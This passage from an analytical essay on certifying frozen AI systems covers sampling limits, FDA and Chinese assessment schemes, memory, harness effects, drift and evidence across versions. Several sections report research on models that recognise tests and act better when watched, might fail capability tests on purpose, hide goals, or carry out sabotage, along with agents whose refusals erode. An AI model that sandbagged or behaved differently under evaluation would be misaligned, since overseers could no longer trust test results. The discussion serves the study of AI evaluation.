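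The cost of the search does. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, the number of prompts that are 1,000 tokens long is

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = (10^5)^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}.$$

If a trillion computers had each checked a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would by now have finished the prompts of eight tokens, but not those of nine. Excluding gibberish, which makes up most of these prompts, doesn't help much. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would still be $10^{1{,}000}$ prompts of full length.

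Gumbau Mezquita makes the same point with complexity theory. In the worst case, checking a fixed finite system is "PSPACE-hard", meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. If P ≠ PSPACE, no method can do all of these checks in polynomial time. This doesn't support the paper's stronger conclusion that some of them must take exponential time. Hardness results also describe how the work grows across a family of problems, so they can't show that a particular system is hard to check.

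The paper's example is chess, which has about $10^{44}$ positions. Each has a correct move, but nobody could go through them all. However, programmers have gone through every position with seven pieces or fewer, about $4 \times 10^{14}$ in total, and stored the result of perfect play for each. An assessor could use those tables to certify exactly how a chess program plays such endgames, but could not certify its opening play in the same way.

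A proof can sometimes replace the search. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved safety properties of small neural networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 neurons. The engineers could write their requirements as numerical inequalities. Nobody knows how to write "gives no dangerous medical advice" in that form, so a computer with unlimited power could produce every answer a general assistant might give but could not identify the failures.

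### Knowing what to sample

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, made the best-known version of this objection in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Safety engineers assess a system for a particular use, because hazards come from the use as much as from the system. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, state an "operational design domain", which lists the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models lack such a boundary, so assessing their overall risks is intractable. She recommends defining a boundary for each application.

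The retina software's operating conditions specify which patients and cameras the assessor should sample, and its task determines what counts as a failure. For a general assistant, the assessor has to invent both the sample and the definition of failure. The same paragraph about explosives may be a good answer for a chemistry teacher and a dangerous one for somebody else.

A test built from a list of uses can miss a great deal. Let $w$ be the share of real use that belongs to kinds the test left out, and $p$ the highest failure rate the test allows for the kinds it covered. Without further assumptions, all that follows is

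$$\text{failure rate in use} \le (1-w)\,p + w.$$

Suppose 30,000 trials without a failure have put $p$ at 1 in 10,000. If 2% of real use falls outside the kinds tested, the bound rises to about 2%, which is 200 times as high. More trials of the listed uses would hardly lower it.

An assessor with access to real conversations can do better, because a random sample of them includes unlisted uses roughly in proportion to how common they are. 30,000 clean conversations therefore do support a bound of 1 in 10,000 for the whole mix. The assessor can also estimate how much of the mix the sample has missed, using a rule that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next use is of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the size of the sample. If 600 kinds appeared exactly once in the 30,000 conversations, about 2% of further use will be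 of kinds the assessor hasn't seen.

Serious difficulties remain. There are no real conversations to sample before release, and the mix of conversations changes afterwards as people discover new uses. Somebody also has to recognise each bad answer, often without knowing who asked or why. An average failure rate can also hide failures concentrated in one area. With ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 1,000 failures a day, and all of them could be wrong doses of the same drug.

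Random samples are also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's refusals, 30,000 random trials will probably find none. An attacker who tries a million varied prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a clever attacker will need far fewer.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that the model responds to a test case as it would to the same request in real use. That assumption is doubtful for recent language models. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave several models a mixture of tests and real conversations. In pairs of one test and one real conversation, the best model rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Schoen, Nitishinskaya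 and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that this recognition also affects behaviour. The models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being tested.

A frozen model can still behave well on every input that looks like a test and badly on others, because test prompts and real ones usually differ.

A system doesn't have to be general to behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers had written that rule deliberately, and investigators were eventually able to find it in the code. A language model may learn a similar rule in training without anyone intending it, and nobody can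 yet reliably detect such a rule by inspecting the model's weights.

A test provides less evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model recognises 90% of the test cases and behaves well on those whatever it would do in real use, a clean run of 30,000 cases contains only 3,000 informative ones. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. This assumes the unrecognised cases resemble real use, which is optimistic because they may be the easy ones. If the model recognises every case, the test gives no bound.

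Assessors can make tests harder to recognise by using real inputs. For example, they can send the new model copies of actual user requests and withhold its answers from the users. The model then has few clues that it is being tested, because the requests are real. This works less well for an agent that acts over many steps, because somebody has to simulate the results of its actions, and a flaw in the simulation can reveal the test.

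### Smaller claims

A narrower certificate avoids many of these problems. An assessor could certify that one frozen version of a model is fit for one job, such as ranking emergency department patients by urgency, until a stated date. Hospital records can provide a sample of cases for testing, and experienced nurses can judge the rankings. The certificate holds only if the product built around the model restricts it to that job.

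To show that a general system lacks a dangerous ability, an assessor doesn't have to know what else people do with it. Suppose a certain cyberattack requires finding a flaw in a program, writing code to exploit it and then avoiding detection. A model that consistently fails at a simplified version of any one of these steps can't carry out the whole attack alone. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument of this type. It starts with ways the model could cause harm, then moves to test tasks that stand in for them and to the model's results on those tasks.

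The weak point is that the testers may not have got the best performance out of the model. A better prompt might have turned a failure into a success, and a model that recognised the test could have failed on purpose. Such claims also become harder to support as models improve. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make certain weapons.

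Anthropic later published something close to a complete safety case for the same model. Its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the risk that the model might, on its own initiative, act in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by undermining safety research. The company judged this risk very low but not completely negligible. It was moderately confident of its two main premises, that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complicated sabotage without being caught. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall assessment of the risk.

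How much the two premises, about the model's goals and its abilities, back each other up depends on whether they would fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10% chance of being false. If they are independent, the chance that both are false is 1%. But a model that hid its goals during testing might also have hidden its abilities, in which case the chance could be as high as 10%. The premise about goals is probably weaker, since it depends on how the model behaved in situations it may have recognised as tests. Failure on a hard task is more convincing evidence that the model lacks an ability, at least if the model also does its best on similar tasks where it has no reason to hold back.

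The report has most of the parts of a certificate. It names a version, a hazard, the conditions of use and the evidence. But the maker wrote it, so even with METR's review it is closer to a self-declaration checked by an outsider.

### An examination for medical devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. On the sampling problem, DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency's view that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". The FDA suggests assessing a device somewhat as medical authorities assess a doctor, with an examination, then practice under observation, then periodic checks.

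The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps makers through FDA review, gives examples from the paper:

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives information** | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising how to adjust an insulin dose |
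| **Acts by itself** | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

A maker couldn't move its device to a safer part of this grid by adding "talk to your doctor" to each answer. The FDA also wants to judge whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions to the patient.

The examination would cover up to ten areas. Three concern safety, including whether the device recognises an emergency, stays within its purpose under pressure and indicates when it is uncertain. Four cover clinical skills such as knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses and explaining things clearly. Two test whether results hold up when someone rephrases a question or when patients speak differently. The tenth applies to agents, which must detect when a tool has failed and get a person's approval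 before an irreversible step. Excessive caution also counts as a failure, whether the device refuses too much or sends everyone to the emergency department.

According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), makers would fix the scope of the tests, the scoring rules, the expert judges and the pass marks in advance. They would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The options range from running the device on old patient records to a prospective clinical study, and include conversations with trained actors and "shadow deployment", in which the device works on live cases but its outputs don't affect anyone's care. The FDA presents shadow deployment as a check on clinical performance, but it is also a good answer to test recognition, for the reason given above.

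One weakness of the analogy with doctors is that abilities tend to go together more in people than in language models. Examiners can pass a student after a few hundred questions because someone who can work out a difficult dose can almost always convert grams to milligrams. Language models sometimes solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one. The examination is informative about untested cases only as far as success on the tested ones predicts success on the others. Makers could measure this by leaving whole topics out of the examination, predicting the device's results on them and then checking the predictions.

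The agency also suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician in practice. That is a sensible standard for average performance, but doctors' mistakes are more spread out than a device's. Suppose a rare drug reaction brings 5,000 patients a year to hospital and 2% of doctors would fail to recognise it. Doctors would miss about 100 of these patients, scattered over many hospitals. If every hospital relied on one device, and that device had a 2% chance of being unable to recognise the reaction, the expected number missed would also be 100. A comparison of averages would therefore rate the device and the doctors equally, even though the device would miss either nobody or all 5,000.

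Testing also takes a lot of clinicians' time. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% in each of the ten areas takes about 300 cases without a failure per area, or 12,000 in total if the maker has to show it separately for four groups of patients. If three clinicians spend five minutes each on every case, they need 3,000 hours. Innolitics says the FDA is open to using a language model as the judge, provided that it is as independent as a human expert would have to be. But if the judge catches only half of the dangerous answers, a bound of 1% is really a bound of 2%, and a judge built on a model similar to the device's may miss the mistakes the device tends to make.

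### Certifying the device instead of the model

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that makers would have to evaluate the finished device, not the general model inside it. This is the most important choice in the discussion paper. It ties the evidence to a stated use, as Khlaaf advises, though the FDA may not have had her work in mind.

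It does consider that the developer of a general model could voluntarily file confidential details with the agency, such as where the training data came from and how the model fails in medical settings. Device makers could then refer to that file. As Innolitics explains, the file wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe.

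As a precedent, Innolitics cites an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, a fixed protocol makes the clinical decisions, and a clinician supervises. The general part of the system, the language model, therefore has little room to cause harm.

The agency also asks whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a notable theme of the paper. The argument for this exchange is good if the device stays fixed, because every monitored use adds evidence about the same version. A device used 1,000 times a day would produce 30,000 observations in a month, all from real patients, with no risk that the device treats them as a test. However, the argument depends on how good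 the monitoring is, and the first patients bear the extra risk.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is not guidance and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority for these approaches. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

### What the comments asked for

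According to RAPS's *GenAI*, stakeholders offered the FDA competing views. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) rejects general "competency". The Chamber asks the FDA to test devices on specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when a case is urgent, under defined conditions, and to record where they are unreliable. The Chamber has an interest in lighter regulation, but its position here is the more cautious one, because a certificate of competency encourages people to trust a device with tasks that nobody tested.

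The Chamber also worries that if a small difference in wording moves a device into a much more demanding category on the risk grid, makers will design devices to avoid that category instead of reducing the risk. It wants objective criteria and worked examples for categorising devices, and it objects to treating every device for patients as riskier than one for doctors.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because they think developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This is plausible for faults that a developer can reproduce, but a hospital may be better placed to notice when its staff start using a device for a different purpose. For a general system, such a change in use is one of the main reasons a certificate stops applying.

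The most basic criticism, made by Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is that the FDA doesn't explain how makers should write down what a device with such varied outputs is intended to do. Lenz argues that pass marks should follow from that intent. Without a written statement of it, a maker can fix its pass mark in advance, as the agency wants, and still choose one that means little. Lenz also doubts that the FDA will accept less evidence before release, since it has been reluctant to do so for other devices.

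### China's question banks

China already requires general systems themselves to be assessed. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, sets out the tests, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025.

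The 2024 document supplies the missing list. It names 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of other people's rights. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. For the assessment, human reviewers examine the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

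Two further tests concern refusals. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a similar sample that it should answer. The second requirement stops a service from passing by refusing everything.

These pass marks are clear but not strict. A service that gives acceptable answers only 89% of the time falls below the standard, but it would still pass a 1,000-question test about one time in six. If a service wrongly answers 5% of forbidden questions, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. That may be tolerable for an offensive joke but not for instructions for a weapon, yet both count the same towards an overall pass mark.

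The provider writes the question bank and may carry out the assessment itself, so it could train the model on questions very similar to those in the test. The document recommends refreshing the bank regularly, which helps a little. After an important update, the provider has to assess the service again.

| | FDA discussion paper | China's 2024 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A finished device with a medical purpose | A generative AI service for the public |
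| Test cases | The maker chooses them in advance, according to risk | At least 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 or more |
| Pass mark | None given, but possibly the performance of clinicians | 90% acceptable answers, plus limits on refusals |
| After an update | Possibly the same examination again | A new assessment if the update is important |
| Status | Open for discussion | In force |

China's approach shows that a regulator can assess a fixed general system on a large scale if the regulator is willing to define failure itself. The provider mainly obtains evidence of compliance with rules about content. The fifth group of risks concerns accuracy in demanding uses such as medical information and automatic control, so the document treats these uses as needing more than the general test.

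### Claims an assessor can and cannot support

For one frozen version, the difference lies less in how general the model is than in how general the claim is:

| Claim | Can an assessor certify it? |
|---|---|
| It ranks emergency patients at these hospitals as well as experienced nurses do | Yes, with enough real cases |
| At most 1 in 10,000 of last month's answers was dangerous | Yes, if the judges can recognise a dangerous answer |
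| It can't carry out a certain type of attack | For a limited time, if the testers drew out its full ability |
| Nobody can get it to explain how to make a poison | No, only that a named team failed after a stated effort |
| It has no hidden goals | Not with current methods |
| It is safe for any use | No |

The last claim fails because no sample can represent uses that nobody has thought of yet, and because nobody has defined what counts as safe for all of them.

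An assessor can go some way towards certifying a general system by sampling uses instead of single answers. Suppose a provider has records of thousands of different uses. The assessor draws 59 at random and tests each one thoroughly enough to decide whether the model is fit for it. If the model passes all 59, the assessor can be 95% confident that it is fit for at least 95% of the uses in those records, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. This would be a real certificate for a general system, although an expensive one. It wouldn't show whether the model is fit for a particular hospital's use, so the hospital would still need a test of that use.

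## What still changes when the model is frozen

A certificate for a general system has to name one frozen version, but users also depend on the software around the model. The certificate is about behaviour, and a frozen model can behave very differently when its input text changes. Memory and retrieved documents can therefore affect what the certificate covers, although the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sets them aside as a more manageable problem because they leave the weights unchanged.

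### Memory that builds up in ordinary use

Suppose an assistant handles messages for a medical practice and keeps notes on its work, including one patient's diabetes treatment and family history. Months later, another patient with diabetes asks about medication. The assistant finds its notes on the first patient and copies details into its reply. This leak happened without an attack, and each note was reasonable to keep.

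This example comes from *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which measured how such failures change as notes accumulate. The researchers gave assistants in a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office a long stream of ordinary requests. After every 200 requests, they gave the same 40 test requests to each assistant, without letting it store them, and to the same model with no memory. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the model without memory had answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to the notes.

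The share of test requests that failed in this way generally rose as the memory grew. It reached 30% to 50% for designs that search widely through old notes, and often stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that keeps only recent ones. These figures overstate the danger in normal use, because the researchers picked requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run. Failure rates were lower with randomly chosen requests, but they also rose as the memory grew.

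Notes about unrelated work can also make an agent more likely to reveal secrets. In a second experiment, agents with access to a developer's files carried out 20 routine tasks in which they should never reveal a password or similar secret. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed secrets more often when given up to 20,000 tokens of notes about other, harmless work.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger change in a coding agent. The agent worked through three rounds of software problems and summarised the strategies it had learned. With those summaries in its input, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change. A certificate that this agent refuses at least 95% of such requests would have stopped being true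 within the three rounds.

A certificate can keep memory constant by requiring the harness to wipe it after each task, but users then have to explain their circumstances again for each task. Keeping only recent notes is a reasonable compromise if the assessor tests the assistant with several different full memories instead of an empty one, because both the amount and the content of the notes matter. The Oxford initiative's remedy, deleting the harmful document, helps less here because often no single note is harmful. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a filter that inspects the retrieved notes before the model answers. It caught 97% of the unsafe cases in the medical practice and 98% in the university office, but its scores imply that about half of its alarms were false.

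### Documents, instructions and tools

An assistant that looks up drug doses can change its advice when somebody edits the hospital's guidelines. The certificate can restrict the assistant to one edition of the guidelines, but the assistant will then keep repeating any dose that the hospital has since corrected. It may be better to certify only that the assistant reports the guidelines faithfully, and to let named staff edit them. If the assistant searches the open web, neither the maker nor the assessor can keep the documents from changing.

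Instructions are the easiest part to freeze, because they are text that the maker controls. But once they are frozen, the maker can't correct a bad instruction the same day without going back to the assessor.

A certificate can also list tools such as a calculator or a search of patient records, with their versions, at little loss to the product. But it can't list tools that an agent will write or download later. In tests by Shao and colleagues, agents built on leading models of the time created and reused tools with potential security flaws in over 76% of cases, and failed to recognise and reject malicious outside tools nearly 93% of the time. Restricting such an agent to listed tools would protect its users but remove much of the reason for having it. The alternative is an acceptance gate for each new tool.

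### Gains that don't come from the model

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements in a system's abilities that don't come from a better model. These gains come from more computation per answer, additions such as tools and control software, and restricted assets such as classified data. One of the paper's examples is Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to discover a "zero day", a security flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

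Developers can't try every such addition before release. This matters most for claims that a model can't carry out some attack, because a better harness could make the attack possible next year without new weights. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what somebody with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. An assessor can test a claim like that, though it will need renewing as techniques improve.

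The paper contains no new measurements. It discusses the objection that the model still sets the limit, since many of the most impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier.

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) tried to measure how much everything around the model contributes. SEA is an agent that repairs software and changes itself while its base model stays frozen. It learns which short strategy instruction to add to the prompt, such as to explore broadly or to make the smallest possible edit. It also searches through small edits to the code and repairs faults in its own editing procedure. To guide the search, it writes tests from the bug description and keeps only those that the unrepaired program fails. Sengupta used the official tests only for the final score.

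The benchmark was a set of 52 real software tasks. For two models, Sengupta ran a proper control, with the same surrounding software but the self-improvement methods switched off:

| Frozen model | Tasks solved, methods off | Tasks solved, methods on |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 24 of 52 | 28 of 52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 52 | 34 of 52 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and a repeat can differ by more than either gain in the table. In another part of the experiment, a GPT-5.5 run was meant to test a gate for harness edits, but the gate accepted none, so the agent ran with the control's settings. It solved 36 tasks, seven more than the control. Every GPT-5.5 configuration solved the same 17 tasks and none solved another 10, while the remaining 25 were solved by some configurations but not others. If each run had an independent 50% chance of solving each of those 25, it would beat an identical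 run by five or more tasks about 10% of the time.

The gains are therefore plausible but not established. Three other models also improved, in a looser comparison without that control. The choice of model mattered more, since without the methods the weakest model solved 18 tasks and the strongest solved 28. But with the methods, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini solved 29, about as many as GPT-5.5 without them, so a certificate that names only the weights is a poor guide to which product is more capable.

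An assessor can keep the harness constant by specifying its exact version. On Sengupta's figures, the system would then solve four or five fewer of the 52 tasks, if the gains from harness edits are real. The main runs left out the gate for harness edits because it took too long, so they don't show that a gate could approve such edits quickly enough to be practical.

### More computation per answer

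Suppose a frozen model finds a working attack on a program in 2% of attempts, and a computer can check whether each attack works. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. More computation can also make up for a weaker model. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

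A company that runs a product can limit the tokens and attempts for each request, and a certificate can state the limit. But the limit will give users with hard problems worse answers, and it won't stop somebody who sends the same request 100 times, or who has downloaded the weights and runs them privately. A certificate that a model can't do something should therefore state how many attempts the testers gave it.

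### Different answers to the same question

A frozen language model can give different answers to the same prompt, even when its makers set it always to choose the most likely next token, which should remove the randomness. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that researchers sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

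The variation comes from the way servers group requests. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total very slightly. The order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. Occasionally the difference changes which of two tokens the model picks, and the answers diverge from there.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations to keep the order the same, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% for a later version of the method, but still recommends the method mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

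A certificate could require this method, but it would also have to specify the hardware and software versions, because answers can still differ between them. A slowdown of a third seems hard to justify for most products, since an assessor can allow for random variation by repeating trials. The method is more useful when investigators need to reproduce a harmful answer exactly.

### A new model under the old name

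A supplier can replace a model without changing its name, and the maker of a product that calls the model over the internet may not notice. The maker never holds the weights, so it can't compare their digital fingerprint with the one on the certificate.

If answers were exactly reproducible, the maker could send the same 100 saved prompts every night, and any difference would show that something had changed, though perhaps only the hardware. Because answers normally vary at random, the maker has to compare failure rates instead. If it knows that the old rate was 1%, it needs about 1,200 prompts for a 90% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

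A contract for access to a dated version of a model protects the maker only until the contract ends. A hospital that wants full control can run a model on its own computers, but it can then use only models whose developers release the weights, and it loses the supplier's automatic fixes.

### A risk score whose formula never changed

Even a fixed system can stop meeting its requirement. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score to find patients who are likely to go into hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for more than five million veterans a year, using its original coefficients, which came from 2016 data. They treated roughly the top 10% as high-risk.

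| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who went into hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| High-risk patients who did so | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Share of these outcomes that the score caught | About 48% | About 48% |
| Patients classified correctly overall | 89.9% | 89.9% |

The fall in the second row meant that about 18,000 more patients were wrongly flagged as high-risk, but the formula had not necessarily become much worse at ranking patients. The score flags the same share of patients every year, and it caught about the same share of the bad outcomes. When those outcomes became about a fifth rarer, so did correct warnings. That alone would have lowered the 18.3% to about 14.5%. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, and the largest shifts in patients' data came with the COVID-19 pandemic.

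Whether a certificate remains true therefore depends on how its requirement is worded. With the same formula, a certificate for 85% overall accuracy would still have been true of the 2020 scores, but one requiring that at least 16% of flagged patients go into hospital or die would have been false.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, report a related problem with a Google system that reads mammograms. They used data from 2016 to set its cut-off for recalling women, then ran it in the background at 12 London sites in 2023 without affecting anyone's care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service, where the first human reader recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first reader recalled 5.3%. The system still distinguished cancers from normal breasts as well as before,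 but the old cut-off no longer suited the new images. In the older data, the system's recall rate was already higher on images from a newer model of scanner, at 10.9% compared with 6.3% for its predecessor.

After about two weeks, the researchers moved the cut-off, a single number outside the weights, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A certificate that fixed this number would have forbidden the repair, so holding a system fixed can conflict with keeping its performance steady. A change plan could avoid the conflict by stating when and how the maker may reset the cut-off.

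A frozen model's performance does not always decline. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a blood-culture tool for a year during the pandemic and detected no loss of performance. Over longer periods, an unchanged model can be less accurate than a retrained one. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* covers six years and reports average accuracy of 83.0% for an unchanged model and 85.9% for one retrained every six months. *High Time for Pathology AI* mentions a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, but cautions that this doesn't predict how many pathology tools will get worse.

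### Holding the whole system fixed

For a hospital assistant that advises staff on medicines, "model version 4, frozen" would leave most of the system open to change. A certificate that made "fixed" mean something would have to cover at least these parts:

| Part | What the certificate could name | What the hospital gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fingerprint of the weights, or a dated version under contract | Later improvements |
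| Instructions, tools and control software | Exact text and versions | Same-day corrections and new tools |
| Memory | Wiped after each patient | Continuity between visits |
| Documents | One edition of the guidelines | The latest advice |
| Computation | Maximum tokens and attempts | Some success on hard cases |
| Generation | Sampling settings, plus hardware and software if answers must be identical | Speed, if answers must be identical |
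| Surroundings | Patients, wards and equipment, with limits on how far the mix may shift | Use outside those limits |

A hospital that ran the assistant on its own computers could hold everything fixed except the last row, so it would still have to monitor its mix of patients. This is realistic for a product with one purpose and few outside connections. An agent that searches the web, writes its own tools and remembers its users would lose most of its value if it were restricted in the same way.

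If the agent's memory and the web pages it reads counted as inputs, the agent would formally be a fixed system. But the tests would then have to represent the memories and pages it will encounter over the certified period, including many that don't exist yet.

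## How much safety evidence carries over to the next version

Most products eventually change, leaving the assessor with test results for a version no longer in use. Supporters of locking treat those results as void for the new version, while supporters of change plans and continuous renewal let some of them count. Much of their dispute is about how often a small change to a system makes a large difference to its safety. The earlier figure of 30,000 new trials a day is based on the assumption that no results carry over, which is too strict for some changes and about right for others.

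### Inheriting confidence from the old version

Some regulators already accept safety evidence from an earlier version. French railway law, for example, requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as the one before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, quantified how much such a claim is worth as evidence. They were considering systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, where the new version does the same job in the same plant.

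Suppose a hospital assistant answers questions about drug doses, and an assessor holds two beliefs. One is 99% confidence that the old version gives a dangerous answer at most once in 1,000 uses, which about 4,600 uses without a failure would support. The other is 90% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Both are true with a probability of at least $0.90 - 0.01 = 0.89$, and the new version's failure rate is then at most 0.001. In the remaining 0.11, the assessor knows nothing, so the most cautious assumption is that the new version fails every time. The worst-case expected failure rate is therefore

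$$0.89 \times 0.001 + 0.11 \times 1 \approx 0.111,$$

or one dangerous answer in nine. An excellent old record is worth very little here, because the 11% of doubt swamps it.

Now suppose the new version passes 1,000 tests without a failure. A version that always fails couldn't have passed any, so the worst case is now a version bad enough to matter but good enough to have had a fair chance of passing. With 1,000 tests, its failure rate is about 0.002. Such a version passes them all with probability $0.998^{1000} \approx 13.5\%$, compared with 36.8% for one that fails at a rate of 0.001. The clean run cuts the probability of the bad case from 11% to

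$$\frac{0.11 \times 0.135}{0.11 \times 0.135 + 0.89 \times 0.368} \approx 4.3\%,$$

and the worst-case expected rate falls to $0.043 \times 0.002 + 0.957 \times 0.001 \approx 0.00104$. The same method gives these worst cases for other levels of confidence, in failures per 1,000 uses:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | No tests | 10 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
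| 10% | 910 | 106 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 510 | 28 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 111 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 21 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Confidence in the new version matters enormously before testing and hardly at all after 1,000 clean tests. The old record therefore helps most when tests are scarce. An assessor who ignored it and treated every failure rate as equally likely would expect 83 failures per 1,000 uses after 10 clean tests, but only 1 after 1,000. (That method is less cautious, so the comparison is only rough.)

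However many tests the new version passes, the worst-case chance of failure never falls below 1 in 1,000, because the assessor's beliefs allow for the old version being exactly that reliable and the new one being no better. Littlewood and colleagues can remove this limit by adding a belief that the old system may have no faults. If the assessor gives that a probability of 50%, 10,000 tests without a failure bring the worst case down to about 1 in 25,000. That belief may be reasonable for simple shutdown software, but it isn't for a language model.

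Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using everything the assessor believes about the old version's failure rate as the starting point for the new one. This is too optimistic even if the new version is certainly no worse, because if the old version was poor, the new one may be just good enough to pass the tests. In one of their examples, after 100,000 clean tests, the worst case is about three times the figure this method gives.

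How much evidence carries over depends on the grounds for confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. For ordinary software, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% confidence is a cautious figure after a bug fix, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. Adding a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system can justify much higher confidence. They knew of no case in which anyone had quantified this confidence in practice. A developer that retrains a model can't trace the change to a single line of code, so the best guide is how often similar retraining has made other models worse.

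### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

Companies often adapt a finished language model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) gave early evidence that this can accidentally undo safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them 330 requests that the suppliers' policies prohibit. The share of answers with the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

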